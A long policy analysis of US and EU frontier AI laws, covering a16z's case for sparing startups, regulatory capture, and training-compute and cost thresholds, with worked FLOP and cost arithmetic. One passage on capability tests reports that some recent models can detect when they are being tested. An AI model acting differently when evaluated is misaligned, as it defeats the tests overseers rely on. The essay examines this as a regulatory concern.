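Perhaps few small companies have models near the frontier today. Perault says supporters of frontier laws often reassure him that a bill would apply to only three, five or seven developers. But Moonshot, a Beijing startup, is one such company. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable and trained K3 on banned Nvidia servers.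 If he is right about the distillation, a small company can get close to the frontier partly by copying another company's model, and more companies could do the same.

### Whether startups should compete at the frontier on lighter terms

a16z wants more small companies at the frontier, so Perault does not find it reassuring that a law covers only a handful of firms. McCune says he attended a meeting at which Biden administration officials expected only two or three major companies to be able to compete in AI, and wanted tight control over them. Perault also objects to the voluntary commitments that a few companies negotiated with the White House in 2023, because he thinks startups had no seat at the table. Yet two of the original seven companies were Anthropic and Inflection, startups that had begun in 2021 and 2022.

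The argument for lighter rules for startups starts from the claim that they drive innovation. Appenzeller adds that the most interesting markets are probably also those that need the most investment. A duty triggered by high training costs will therefore apply to the startups with the best chance of displacing the largest companies. If it slows them down, he expects a Chinese company to take the lead instead.

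As evidence, Appenzeller says that nearly all of today's most valuable American companies were startups or did not yet exist 20 years ago. He exaggerates, since in 2005 Google took in about $6 billion and Amazon more than $8 billion. But Google was only seven years old then, so his broader point that leaders can change quickly is reasonable.

His opponents reply that a danger is no smaller because the firm is small. Perault raises this objection himself, citing the Spider-Man line about great power and great responsibility. Appenzeller answers that an outside audit would greatly slow down a couple of PhD students, while Meta or Google could hire plenty of lawyers. Audits may burden small teams more, but that doesn't make the students' model any less able to attack a hospital network.

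For some harms, a company's size does matter. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000. With 2,000 users, this will probably never happen, but with a billion users it will happen to about 10,000 people. A small company poses less risk of this kind, at least until it grows, so an exemption based on size makes sense.

Catastrophic misuse is different because it may take only one malicious user, who can look for whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and a seven-person lab with no security staff is probably easier to steal from than Google. A small lab also has less to lose from a penalty.

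Drug regulation keeps the two purposes apart. A biotech startup with no revenue must meet the same standard of safety and effectiveness as Pfizer, but the Food and Drug Administration can waive its application fee, which is more than $4 million, for a small company's first drug. Lawmakers could likewise require the same danger tests of every lab with a high-risk model and pay for the tests of labs that can't afford them. The federal testing office that a16z has proposed could do some of the testing. A free test would still take time, so it would not fully answer Appenzeller's complaint about speed.

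The state laws compromise in another way, by exempting frontier labs with little revenue from the safety framework requirement and, in Illinois, from the outside audit. The audit Appenzeller fears would therefore not apply to his PhD students. Those who worry about catastrophe have the better complaint here, because low revenue exempts a lab from the duties that deal most directly with danger.

### Who gains

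a16z has an obvious financial interest in fewer duties for startups. It leads a 2026 ranking of investors in American AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Leads AI Venture Ranking*, although the scores come from the ranking's own model and don't measure cash invested or returns. Perault says openly that the firm wants long-run financial benefits for itself and its investors. He argues that this gives it a reason to want safe products, because its funds run for ten years and harmful products would damage the market.

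Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, makes the bluntest case against a16z. Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, calls the agenda a wish list for venture capitalists, who oppose Big Tech when it competes with their startups and welcome it when it buys them. Two later deals fit his point about buyouts. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* puts the deals' combined value to a16z at more than $8 billion. Masnick adds that Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

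But a16z has also invested in companies that strict rules on use could hurt. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), an advocacy group's survey of 18 of the firm's investments, covers companion apps linked to suicide and a company that runs fake social media accounts. If a16z wanted only to protect its portfolio, it would have reason to resist rules on use as well.

a16z's founders have also spent heavily on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation and one national rulebook to override state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its other large donors. In this case the champions of Little Tech and the president of a leading lab paid for the same campaign.

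Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The networks' biggest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. McCune says his side's spending is tiny next to a decade of money from effective altruists, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk, but he gives no figures.

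#### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Andreessen and Horowitz accuse incumbents of seeking "a wall of laws and regulations" that new startups can't climb. Anthropic has a lot to protect, since it went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

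The charge is most plausible in the fight over Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, nearly 200 startups in the new Little Tech Association urged the Trump administration not to block them. One founder, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and be "great for Anthropic," because startups would have to buy its models instead. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs, citing security. (A White House official denied that a blanket ban had been seriously discussed.)

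Even in this fight, some big companies took the same side as little ones. Microsoft (2026) argued in a public letter that open weights let startups build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signers, including Nvidia, Amazon, Y Combinator and, later, OpenAI. Nvidia and Amazon have their own reason to support open models, since they sell chips or computing to the companies that run them.

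The charge is weaker against the state frontier laws. They put the most expensive duties on the largest developers, and Anthropic praised the exemptions for startups when it endorsed California's law. A company trying to burden small rivals would normally oppose such exemptions. The laws could still help the largest labs against a rival that has just passed $500 million in revenue, because the same compliance costs would take a larger share of its revenue.

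Companies' interests don't determine what they will ask for, either. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AI executives who had backed Trump's promise to leave the technology alone were asking for formal rules by June, after his administration restricted models case by case.

#### What a motive can show

A motive can't make an argument unsound. a16z would profit if lawmakers believed that fixed costs weigh most on small companies, but that doesn't change the arithmetic. Anthropic's stake in regulation likewise has no bearing on whether a stolen model could break into a bank. Anyone can check the premises of these arguments.

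Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for a fact. Nobody outside a16z can easily check what the unnamed company with $500 million in annualized revenue would have to spend on compliance, or what officials said at the meeting McCune describes. A developer also has an interest in what it reports about its own model's dangers, which is why AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence than OpenAI's word. a16z could provide similar evidence by letting outside researchers examine what its startups have spent on compliance.

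## Training compute as the dividing line

The three state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act all start with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The EU's comparable threshold is 10^25. A developer can estimate where a planned model will fall relative to these thresholds, and what it will cost to train, before renting any chips.

### Counting operations and pricing them

For most language models, a simple formula comes close:

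training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations per parameter.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that this model poses a systemic risk, but the American laws would not cover it, because its training uses only about a third of the compute they require. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 nearly matches this example, with 405 billion parameters and about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

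Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $2 buys 1.44 × 10^18 operations.

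| Training compute | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 6.9 million | $14 million | 29 days |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (the example) | 25 million | $50 million | 104 days |
| 10^26 (US laws and bills) | 69 million | $139 million | 289 days |
| 10^27 | 694 million | $1.4 billion | almost 8 years |

The assumed speed is about 40 percent of Nvidia's advertised maximum for its H100 chip with 16-bit numbers. This is a reasonable guess, since DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model imply about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second on a similar chip. Newer chips are faster. The table covers only chip rental for the final training run, so the whole project would cost more.

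On these assumptions, the seven-person research team with $100 million could buy about 7 × 10^25 operations by spending it all on chips, which is well over the EU's threshold and not far below the American one. So Appenzeller was right that a few PhD students can raise enough money to get near the frontier, at least as the statutes define it.

#### Which operations count

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that regulators would have to keep remeasuring. They acknowledged that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute.

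That advice has dated badly, because developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. The FRONTIER Act counts both, along with fine-tuning. The EU's act also mentions the generation of synthetic training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) goes further and would count discarded versions of a model too, since a developer could otherwise leave much of its work out of the total. (When a company builds on somebody else's model, it is also unclear whose operations count.)

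### Why regulators chose compute

The argument for using training compute as the dividing line has three steps. More training compute reduces a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. A model with lower loss tends to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm, because criminals can use it for more purposes and because more people rely on it.

The first link is the strongest. Researchers have measured how loss falls as compute rises, and they call these regularities scaling laws. The other two are looser. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it mainly because it is practical:

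- A developer can estimate it before training starts, when no model exists to test.
- The calculation is cheap.
- A cloud company can check the total from its own records without seeing the model or its training data.
- A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.
- Compute costs money, so a high threshold exempts most small developers.

The Institute for Law and AI reached much the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 paper that Heim co-wrote.

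Both papers treat a threshold as a first filter. They argue that a developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and that the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would let regulators impose some precautions based on compute alone, as long as regulators can lift those precautions if the model turns out to be harmless. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

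Using training compute as a first filter partly answers the common complaint that a large model may be perfectly safe. If the filter flags a harmless model, the developer pays for an evaluation and the matter can end there. But when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to evaluate it, so nothing later in the process corrects the mistake. Missing dangerous models is therefore the more serious fault in a first filter.

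### Too many models or too few

Frequent critics of compute thresholds include Sara Hooker, Dean Ball and the venture capital firm a16z, though their objections differ. Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on regulating companies instead of models, thinks newer ways of improving models have made compute thresholds brittle.

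| Development | Effect on a fixed threshold |
|---|---|
| Chips become cheaper | Covers too much, as smaller companies can afford to cross it |
| Yesterday's frontier becomes ordinary | Covers too much, as models that no longer worry anyone stay above it |
| Algorithms improve | Misses too much, as a dangerous model needs fewer operations |
| Models spend more compute on answering | Misses too much, as the law counts only training |
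| Developers build narrow or distilled models | Misses too much |
| Developers train across scattered sites | Misses too much, if nobody can check the total |

People who want to spare startups should worry about the first two rows, and people who fear a catastrophe about the other four. Opponents of thresholds tend to confuse the two concerns. In *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, a16z predicted that better algorithms would soon let models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations match the best models of the day, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models." That doesn't follow, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't covered, so better algorithms would leave more capable models outside the law. Only a16z's other argument, that the cost of computing is falling, supports its conclusion.

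#### How fast algorithms improve

In the best-known estimate, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. If the eight-month rate had continued since then, a developer could now match the performance of a model trained at that threshold with about 4 × 10^24 operations. The figure would be about 1.5 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range and about 5 × 10^23 at the fast end, both far below the threshold.

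Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a hobbyist has gained less from better algorithms than these average estimates suggest, and the models most likely to slip under a threshold are those of big, well-funded labs.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026, that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with considerably fewer. These include some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms, and he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

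One commenter on the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10^26. According to the same post, McCandlish confirmed that the compute count includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic isn't staying under 10^26 by leaving that stage out. No outsider can check the number, and it supports Anthropic's own case for a lower threshold. But labs normally keep their compute secret from rivals, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it had a competitive downside.

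If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, it is still a frontier developer. But a Claude model below that threshold is not a frontier model, so the Illinois law does not require a transparency report when Anthropic releases it. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that relying on 10^26 alone also left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

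#### How many models cross each line

Because labs keep their compute figures private, outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed each threshold. The research group Epoch AI identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

A hundred models could come from far fewer companies, since one developer may release a dozen. The forecast may also be too high. McCandlish says people generally overestimate what Anthropic spends on training, and a lab that relies more on better algorithms may cross a fixed threshold less often. Still, the growth supports the critics' first complaint, because a threshold that covered a few models in 2024 will cover scores by 2028, including many well behind the frontier.

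#### Other ways to stay below the line

A model can also perform better after training if it spends longer on each problem. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 8 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning, which would cost a little over a dollar at the assumed prices. A user could buy thousands of such attempts without changing the model's legal status. This matters particularly for hacking, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed many hours to break into AISI's hardened network.

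This objection is strong against using training compute to measure what a finished model can do. It is weaker against using training compute as a first filter, because long reasoning helps a capable model much more than a poor one, and training compute is still related to how capable a model is.

Narrow models are a better example of a gap. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute (2025), has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence. The formula gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, well below both the European and the American figures. Biden's order would have covered such a model, because its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was only 10^23. No later American law in this dispute sets a separate threshold for biology. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with some of these models, which may be reasonable for gene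 synthesis or laboratory safety but doesn't help where those laws don't exist.

Decentralized training worries people because no single cloud company sees the total compute used, which weakens one of the main arguments for using compute as the dividing line. A developer that spreads a run over ten data centers still performs the same number of operations and has the same legal duties. Prime Intellect showed in 2024 that the method works by training INTELLECT-1 on computers across three continents. That model, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/1,600 of the American threshold.

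### How soon the "time bomb" goes off

In a16z's 2025 conversation with Perault, Appenzeller says, "If you pass a law today with any number, it's just a time bomb." He predicts that a single chip will eventually be able to reach the threshold, so a hobbyist could train a regulated model at home.

He credits Intel's first processor, the 4004, with about 100,000 operations a second and the H100 with about 4 quadrillion. That is a 40 billion-fold increase, not the roughly 10 million-fold increase he reports, so he understates his own point.

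His other comparison, that chips went from 4 trillion operations a second to 4 quadrillion in ten years, probably overstates the gain at a thousandfold. Nvidia's figure of 4 quadrillion for the H100 applies to 8-bit numbers and includes a shortcut that skips half the multiplications, while chips from around 2015 reached about 4 trillion with 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers and no shortcut, the H100 performs about 1 quadrillion, a gain of about 250-fold. With the older 32-bit arithmetic, the gain is only about 15-fold. Some of the gain from shorter numbers is real progress for these purposes, because developers train with them and the statutes count every operation alike, but developers rarely use the shortcut in training.

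Even if chips improved a thousandfold in the next decade, the hobbyist would still have to wait a long time. The table is again based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second today.

| Threshold | One chip today | One chip after a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 7.9 years | 2.9 days |
| 10^25 | 790 years | 9.5 months |
| 10^26 | 7,900 years | 7.9 years |

A hobbyist could realistically train a model only at the scale in the first row, 10^23, which is the number Appenzeller chose for his example. Perault then identified it as the EU's threshold, but the EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25. The EU's guidelines do use 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. A16z's worry about home computers therefore has some basis for those lighter duties and almost none for the 10^26 threshold in American law.

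Startups, however, can rent thousands of chips. If a thousandfold faster chip rented for the same $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $139,000. Epoch AI estimates much slower progress, with performance per dollar improving about 30 percent a year. Even at that rate, the cost would fall to around $10 million in ten years, which plenty of startups could pay. A legislature that wrote 10^26 into law and never revised it would therefore probably regulate many small companies by the late 2030s, as a16z fears.

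Chips are not yet cheap enough for an ordinary startup to train a model with 10^26 operations, but the threshold has already started to miss models from a large developer. Anthropic says most of its own new models fall below it.

### Newsom's veto and what he signed a year later

SB 1047's two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, are roughly equivalent at the prices assumed above. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, making the opposite complaint to a16z's. In his veto message, he said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them.

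The first point is a reason to cover more models, but the veto left California covering none. The veto makes more sense alongside Newsom's second point and his demand for rules informed by evidence about where AI was heading. He did not trust compute as the test for which models needed a safety protocol, an outside audit and a shutdown mechanism.

A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26. By then an expert group he had convened had concluded that compute thresholds were useful but worked best in combination with other measures. The duties had also changed. SB 53 requires little more than transparency and incident reports from a company with less than $500 million in revenue, so covering such a company by mistake puts little burden on it. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's view of compute as a filter, but that view doesn't address the smaller models discussed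 in the veto message, which SB 53 also leaves out.

### Testing what a model can do

Lawmakers concerned about dangerous abilities could write those abilities into the law directly. A capability threshold might cover any model that can, for example, break into a well-defended network without help. Tests for that ability would capture gains from better algorithms, narrow training and longer reasoning. AISI's tests on its hardened network revealed a jump in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra that a count of training operations would not have shown.

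Developers have to run a capability test before anyone knows whether the law applies. If every model must be tested, a twelve-person startup has to pay for an evaluation to show that its lease-review model can't carry out a cyberattack. If developers test only when they suspect a problem, the least careful ones will run the fewest tests. Heim and Koessler therefore think capability tests come too late and cost too much to serve as the first filter, though they consider the tests a better guide to risk than compute.

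Tests can also understate a model's ability. A developer that wants to avoid a duty can test its model with poor tools or too little time, and some recent models can detect that they are being tested. A compute threshold also gives developers a reason to undercount, but invoices for rented chips provide a record against which the count can be checked.

Another candidate is pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt limits based partly on loss and not pass each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Unlike raw compute, loss reflects better algorithms, and Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage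 in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a loss limit would miss much of what has recently made models more dangerous. A lab also cannot be sure of a model's loss until training is finished, so a regulator would lose the early notice that compute provides.

The most workable arrangement has two steps. A fairly low compute threshold determines which developers must have their models tested, and the results determine which of them have expensive duties. Anthropic moves partway toward this in its June framework, which says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute. The cheaper the test, the better this arrangement works for startups. AISI's network took months to build, but running a model on it was cheap. A government that built such tests once and let small developers use them free could keep the first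 step from becoming the burden a16z describes.

### Who can change the number

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that any compute threshold will need revision, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower it. Their reasons to raise it are evidence that the models above it are harmless and the arrival of smaller companies that would struggle with the duties. The choice also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack.

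| Measure | Who can act | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary of commerce | Up only |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency reviews the criteria at least once a year | Not specified |

The EU's threshold is the most flexible. The Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve, and can designate a model below it that has comparable capabilities. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The 10^25 figure is therefore less decisive in Europe than its critics often suppose. In California, the first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, so McCandlish's disclosure was timely.

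Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, as published on Representative Lori Trahan's website, would let the under secretary raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency."

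Those instructions can conflict with the under secretary's power, which is only to keep the threshold or raise it. Suppose the first review finds that developers can now train a model capable of attacking a power grid with 5 × 10^25 operations. The bill directs the under secretary to cover such models, which the current threshold misses because algorithms have become more efficient. But lowering the threshold would take another act of Congress, and the bill would meanwhile stop states from filling the gap with most new disclosure, audit and reporting duties of their own.

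There is a good reason to let an agency raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Startups can plan around a law that will never cover more than it does today, and the agency can't use the threshold to expand its own authority. Congress could keep most of that protection and still let the agency lower the threshold, for instance by requiring published evidence of a dangerous capability in models below it and a year's notice.

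A threshold could also rise automatically as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and they forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. This keeps the number of regulated models small, but it assumes that a model's danger depends on how its training compute compares with the largest run. A model able to attack a power grid would still be dangerous after a competitor trained one more than ten times larger, yet the rule would no longer cover it. A company's duties would also depend on how much compute a rival had used, which the rival may keep secret.

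### The fight over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold in 2025 as a starting point, then proposed lowering it to 10²⁵ in June 2026. David Sacks has attacked the lower number repeatedly since Anthropic's draft bill leaked. On October 17 he asked, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." He criticized the threshold again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that smaller developers would face costs that richer labs could absorb, and puts the threshold at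 about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations used to train leading models.

Sacks has a good case on the number alone. Training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the prices assumed earlier. Many startups can already afford that, and the price will keep falling.

But Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported both conditions at the time. If the leaked draft follows the framework, as Anthony Cimino's statement in Mowshowitz's post suggests, the seven-person team with $100 million would be exempt, even though it can afford several times 10^25 operations. Nearly all Silicon Valley companies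 would be exempt too, however cheap chips become. Sacks's prediction would come true only if the draft, or Congress's version of it, kept the compute threshold and dropped the revenue and spending tests.

That worry is plausible because later bills borrowed the 10^26 threshold from Biden's executive order and attached different conditions to it. A lawmaker could do the same with 10^25.

Amodei had answered the general charge in August. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller competitors, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), and he pointed to exemptions based on revenue or spending. McCandlish's December 4 statement comes closest to a reply on the compute figure. If most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the 10^27 that Sacks's side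 treats as typical of the frontier is more than ten times what those models used, and a law with that threshold would cover none of them.

McCandlish also said that the lower figure would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers. He reasoned that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If the rivals' comparable models already exceed 10^26, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover few additional models of theirs but many of Anthropic's. The logic is sound, but the premise is a guess about companies that don't publish their compute, as IT之家's account makes clear.

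*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* makes a better criticism than Sacks's. It accepts that the proposal spares small labs, but argues that the proposal creates a "permissioned frontier," where a startup can experiment freely until it grows large enough to need the outside evaluations and recurring reports that Anthropic already knows how to produce. Raising the threshold back to 10^26 would hardly help such a startup, because by the time it had $500 million in revenue, it could easily afford to train a model above either compute threshold.

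## Training cost, and models built on other developers' models

Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers companies with less money each year. A second threshold in dollars can prevent this. Suppose a law covers only models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations and costs more than $100 million. If a startup can buy those operations for $10 million in ten years, it will be exempt. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, had a dollar threshold of this kind, and so did New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it.

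SB 1047's campaign site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, cited the $100 million figure to reassure startups that the vast majority of them would have "little or no new duties." The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold after 2027 but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. So the agency could not have extended the bill to companies training cheap models, even by lowering the compute threshold.

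The dollar test solves a16z's "time bomb" problem, but it worsens the opposite problem of missing capable models. If a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then in ten years $100 million will pay for roughly 10^27 operations. A law with the dollar test would then miss every model trained with less computing than that, even as better algorithms made such models more capable.

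### What the dollar figures measured

SB 1047 covered a model only if it met both the compute test and the cost test, but Harned wrote in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that meeting either was enough. The difference mattered in 2024. Harned quotes an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million to $100 million, so a model could have crossed the compute threshold and stayed under the dollar one.

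| Measure | Ordinary model | Model built from another model | Further test for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Fine-tuned from a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | None |
| RAISE, March 2025 bill | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Distilled from such a model, at any cost | A frontier model costing more than $5 million, and more than $100 million spent on frontier models in total |
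| RAISE, passed June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Distilled from such a model, costing more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent on frontier models in total |
| RAISE, amended 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | No separate test | More than $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties |

The $5 million figure had little effect in either version of the RAISE Act, though it sounds alarming for startups. The March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) put the figure in its definition of a "large developer." An ordinary frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million, so the $5 million test could matter only for distilled models. The version the Senate passed in June moved the figure to the definition of a distilled frontier model. Both versions also required a large developer to have spent more than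 $100 million in total on frontier models, and in the June version only large developers had duties. A startup that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have been exempt until its 17th model.

Perault described the March arrangement in a16z's later conversation about thresholds. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) did the same in its summary of the original law. Neither description matches the text that passed.

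#### Why New York dropped the cost test

The 2026 amendments removed both the dollar test and the distillation clause. Hochul had complained that the bill lacked specificity. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes her wish for a "unified benchmark" with California and also reports pressure from the technology industry. City & State (2025) describes the governor's proposal as a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened before she signed. None of these explanations is specific to the dollar test, which New York dropped along with much else to match a California law that didn't have one.

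Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* points out that major provisions of the original act would have applied to a developer with a powerful model and little revenue, and that the governor's version exempted such a developer.

The penalties changed too. The March bill capped a first fine at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, so a company that had spent $100 million could be fined up to $5 million, and one that had spent $2 billion up to $100 million. The June version replaced this with a flat maximum of $10 million, which the amendments cut to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A fine that rises with training cost is easier on small labs than a flat one, and setting fines was arguably a better use of the cost figure than setting the threshold.

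### The case against counting costs

In May 2025, while the RAISE bill was pending, Appenzeller and Perault argued that cost thresholds can't separate small developers from large ones. In construction, they said, a regulator can find out what an office tower cost, and the builder of an expensive one is probably a big company. They gave four reasons why AI models are different.

One company may pretrain a model, a second fine-tune it, and a third apply reinforcement learning. Nous Research, for example, has a much smaller range of products than Meta but has built models on top of Meta's Llama. Other developers combine parts of several models. An image generator may use OpenAI's CLIP, which relates pictures to text, and a separate model to produce the image. A regulator would have to decide whether to add up all the training costs.

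The startup may also have no way to learn what the earlier stages cost. Appenzeller said in the later conversation that an open-weight model comes with no record of what it cost, and that even its developer may not know the full cost if the model was built from someone else's model or data. He compared this to asking what the Linux operating system cost, after decades of contributions from thousands of companies.

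Distillation is the third difficulty, because the developer of the large "teacher" model pays for most of the ability that the small "student" model acquires. Counting only the student's training cost makes a capable model look very cheap, but including the teacher's could push a startup over a threshold meant for the teacher's developer.

Appenzeller and Perault estimated that as much as 90 percent of the cost of building a model comes before the final training run, in failed attempts, test runs, data preparation and software. A $100 million threshold that included these costs would cover many more developers than one that counted only the final run.

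#### How much comes before the final run

They did not explain how they calculated the 90 percent, but it is plausible. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that less than $1 billion of this went to the final training runs of the models it released, leaving more than four-fifths for other work. DeepSeek likewise excluded earlier research and experiments from its figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model, and said so at the time.

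McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models supports the same conclusion, though less directly. A run below 10^26 operations would cost under $139 million at the prices assumed earlier. Anthropic spends billions of dollars a year on computing, so several such runs would be a modest part of the total.

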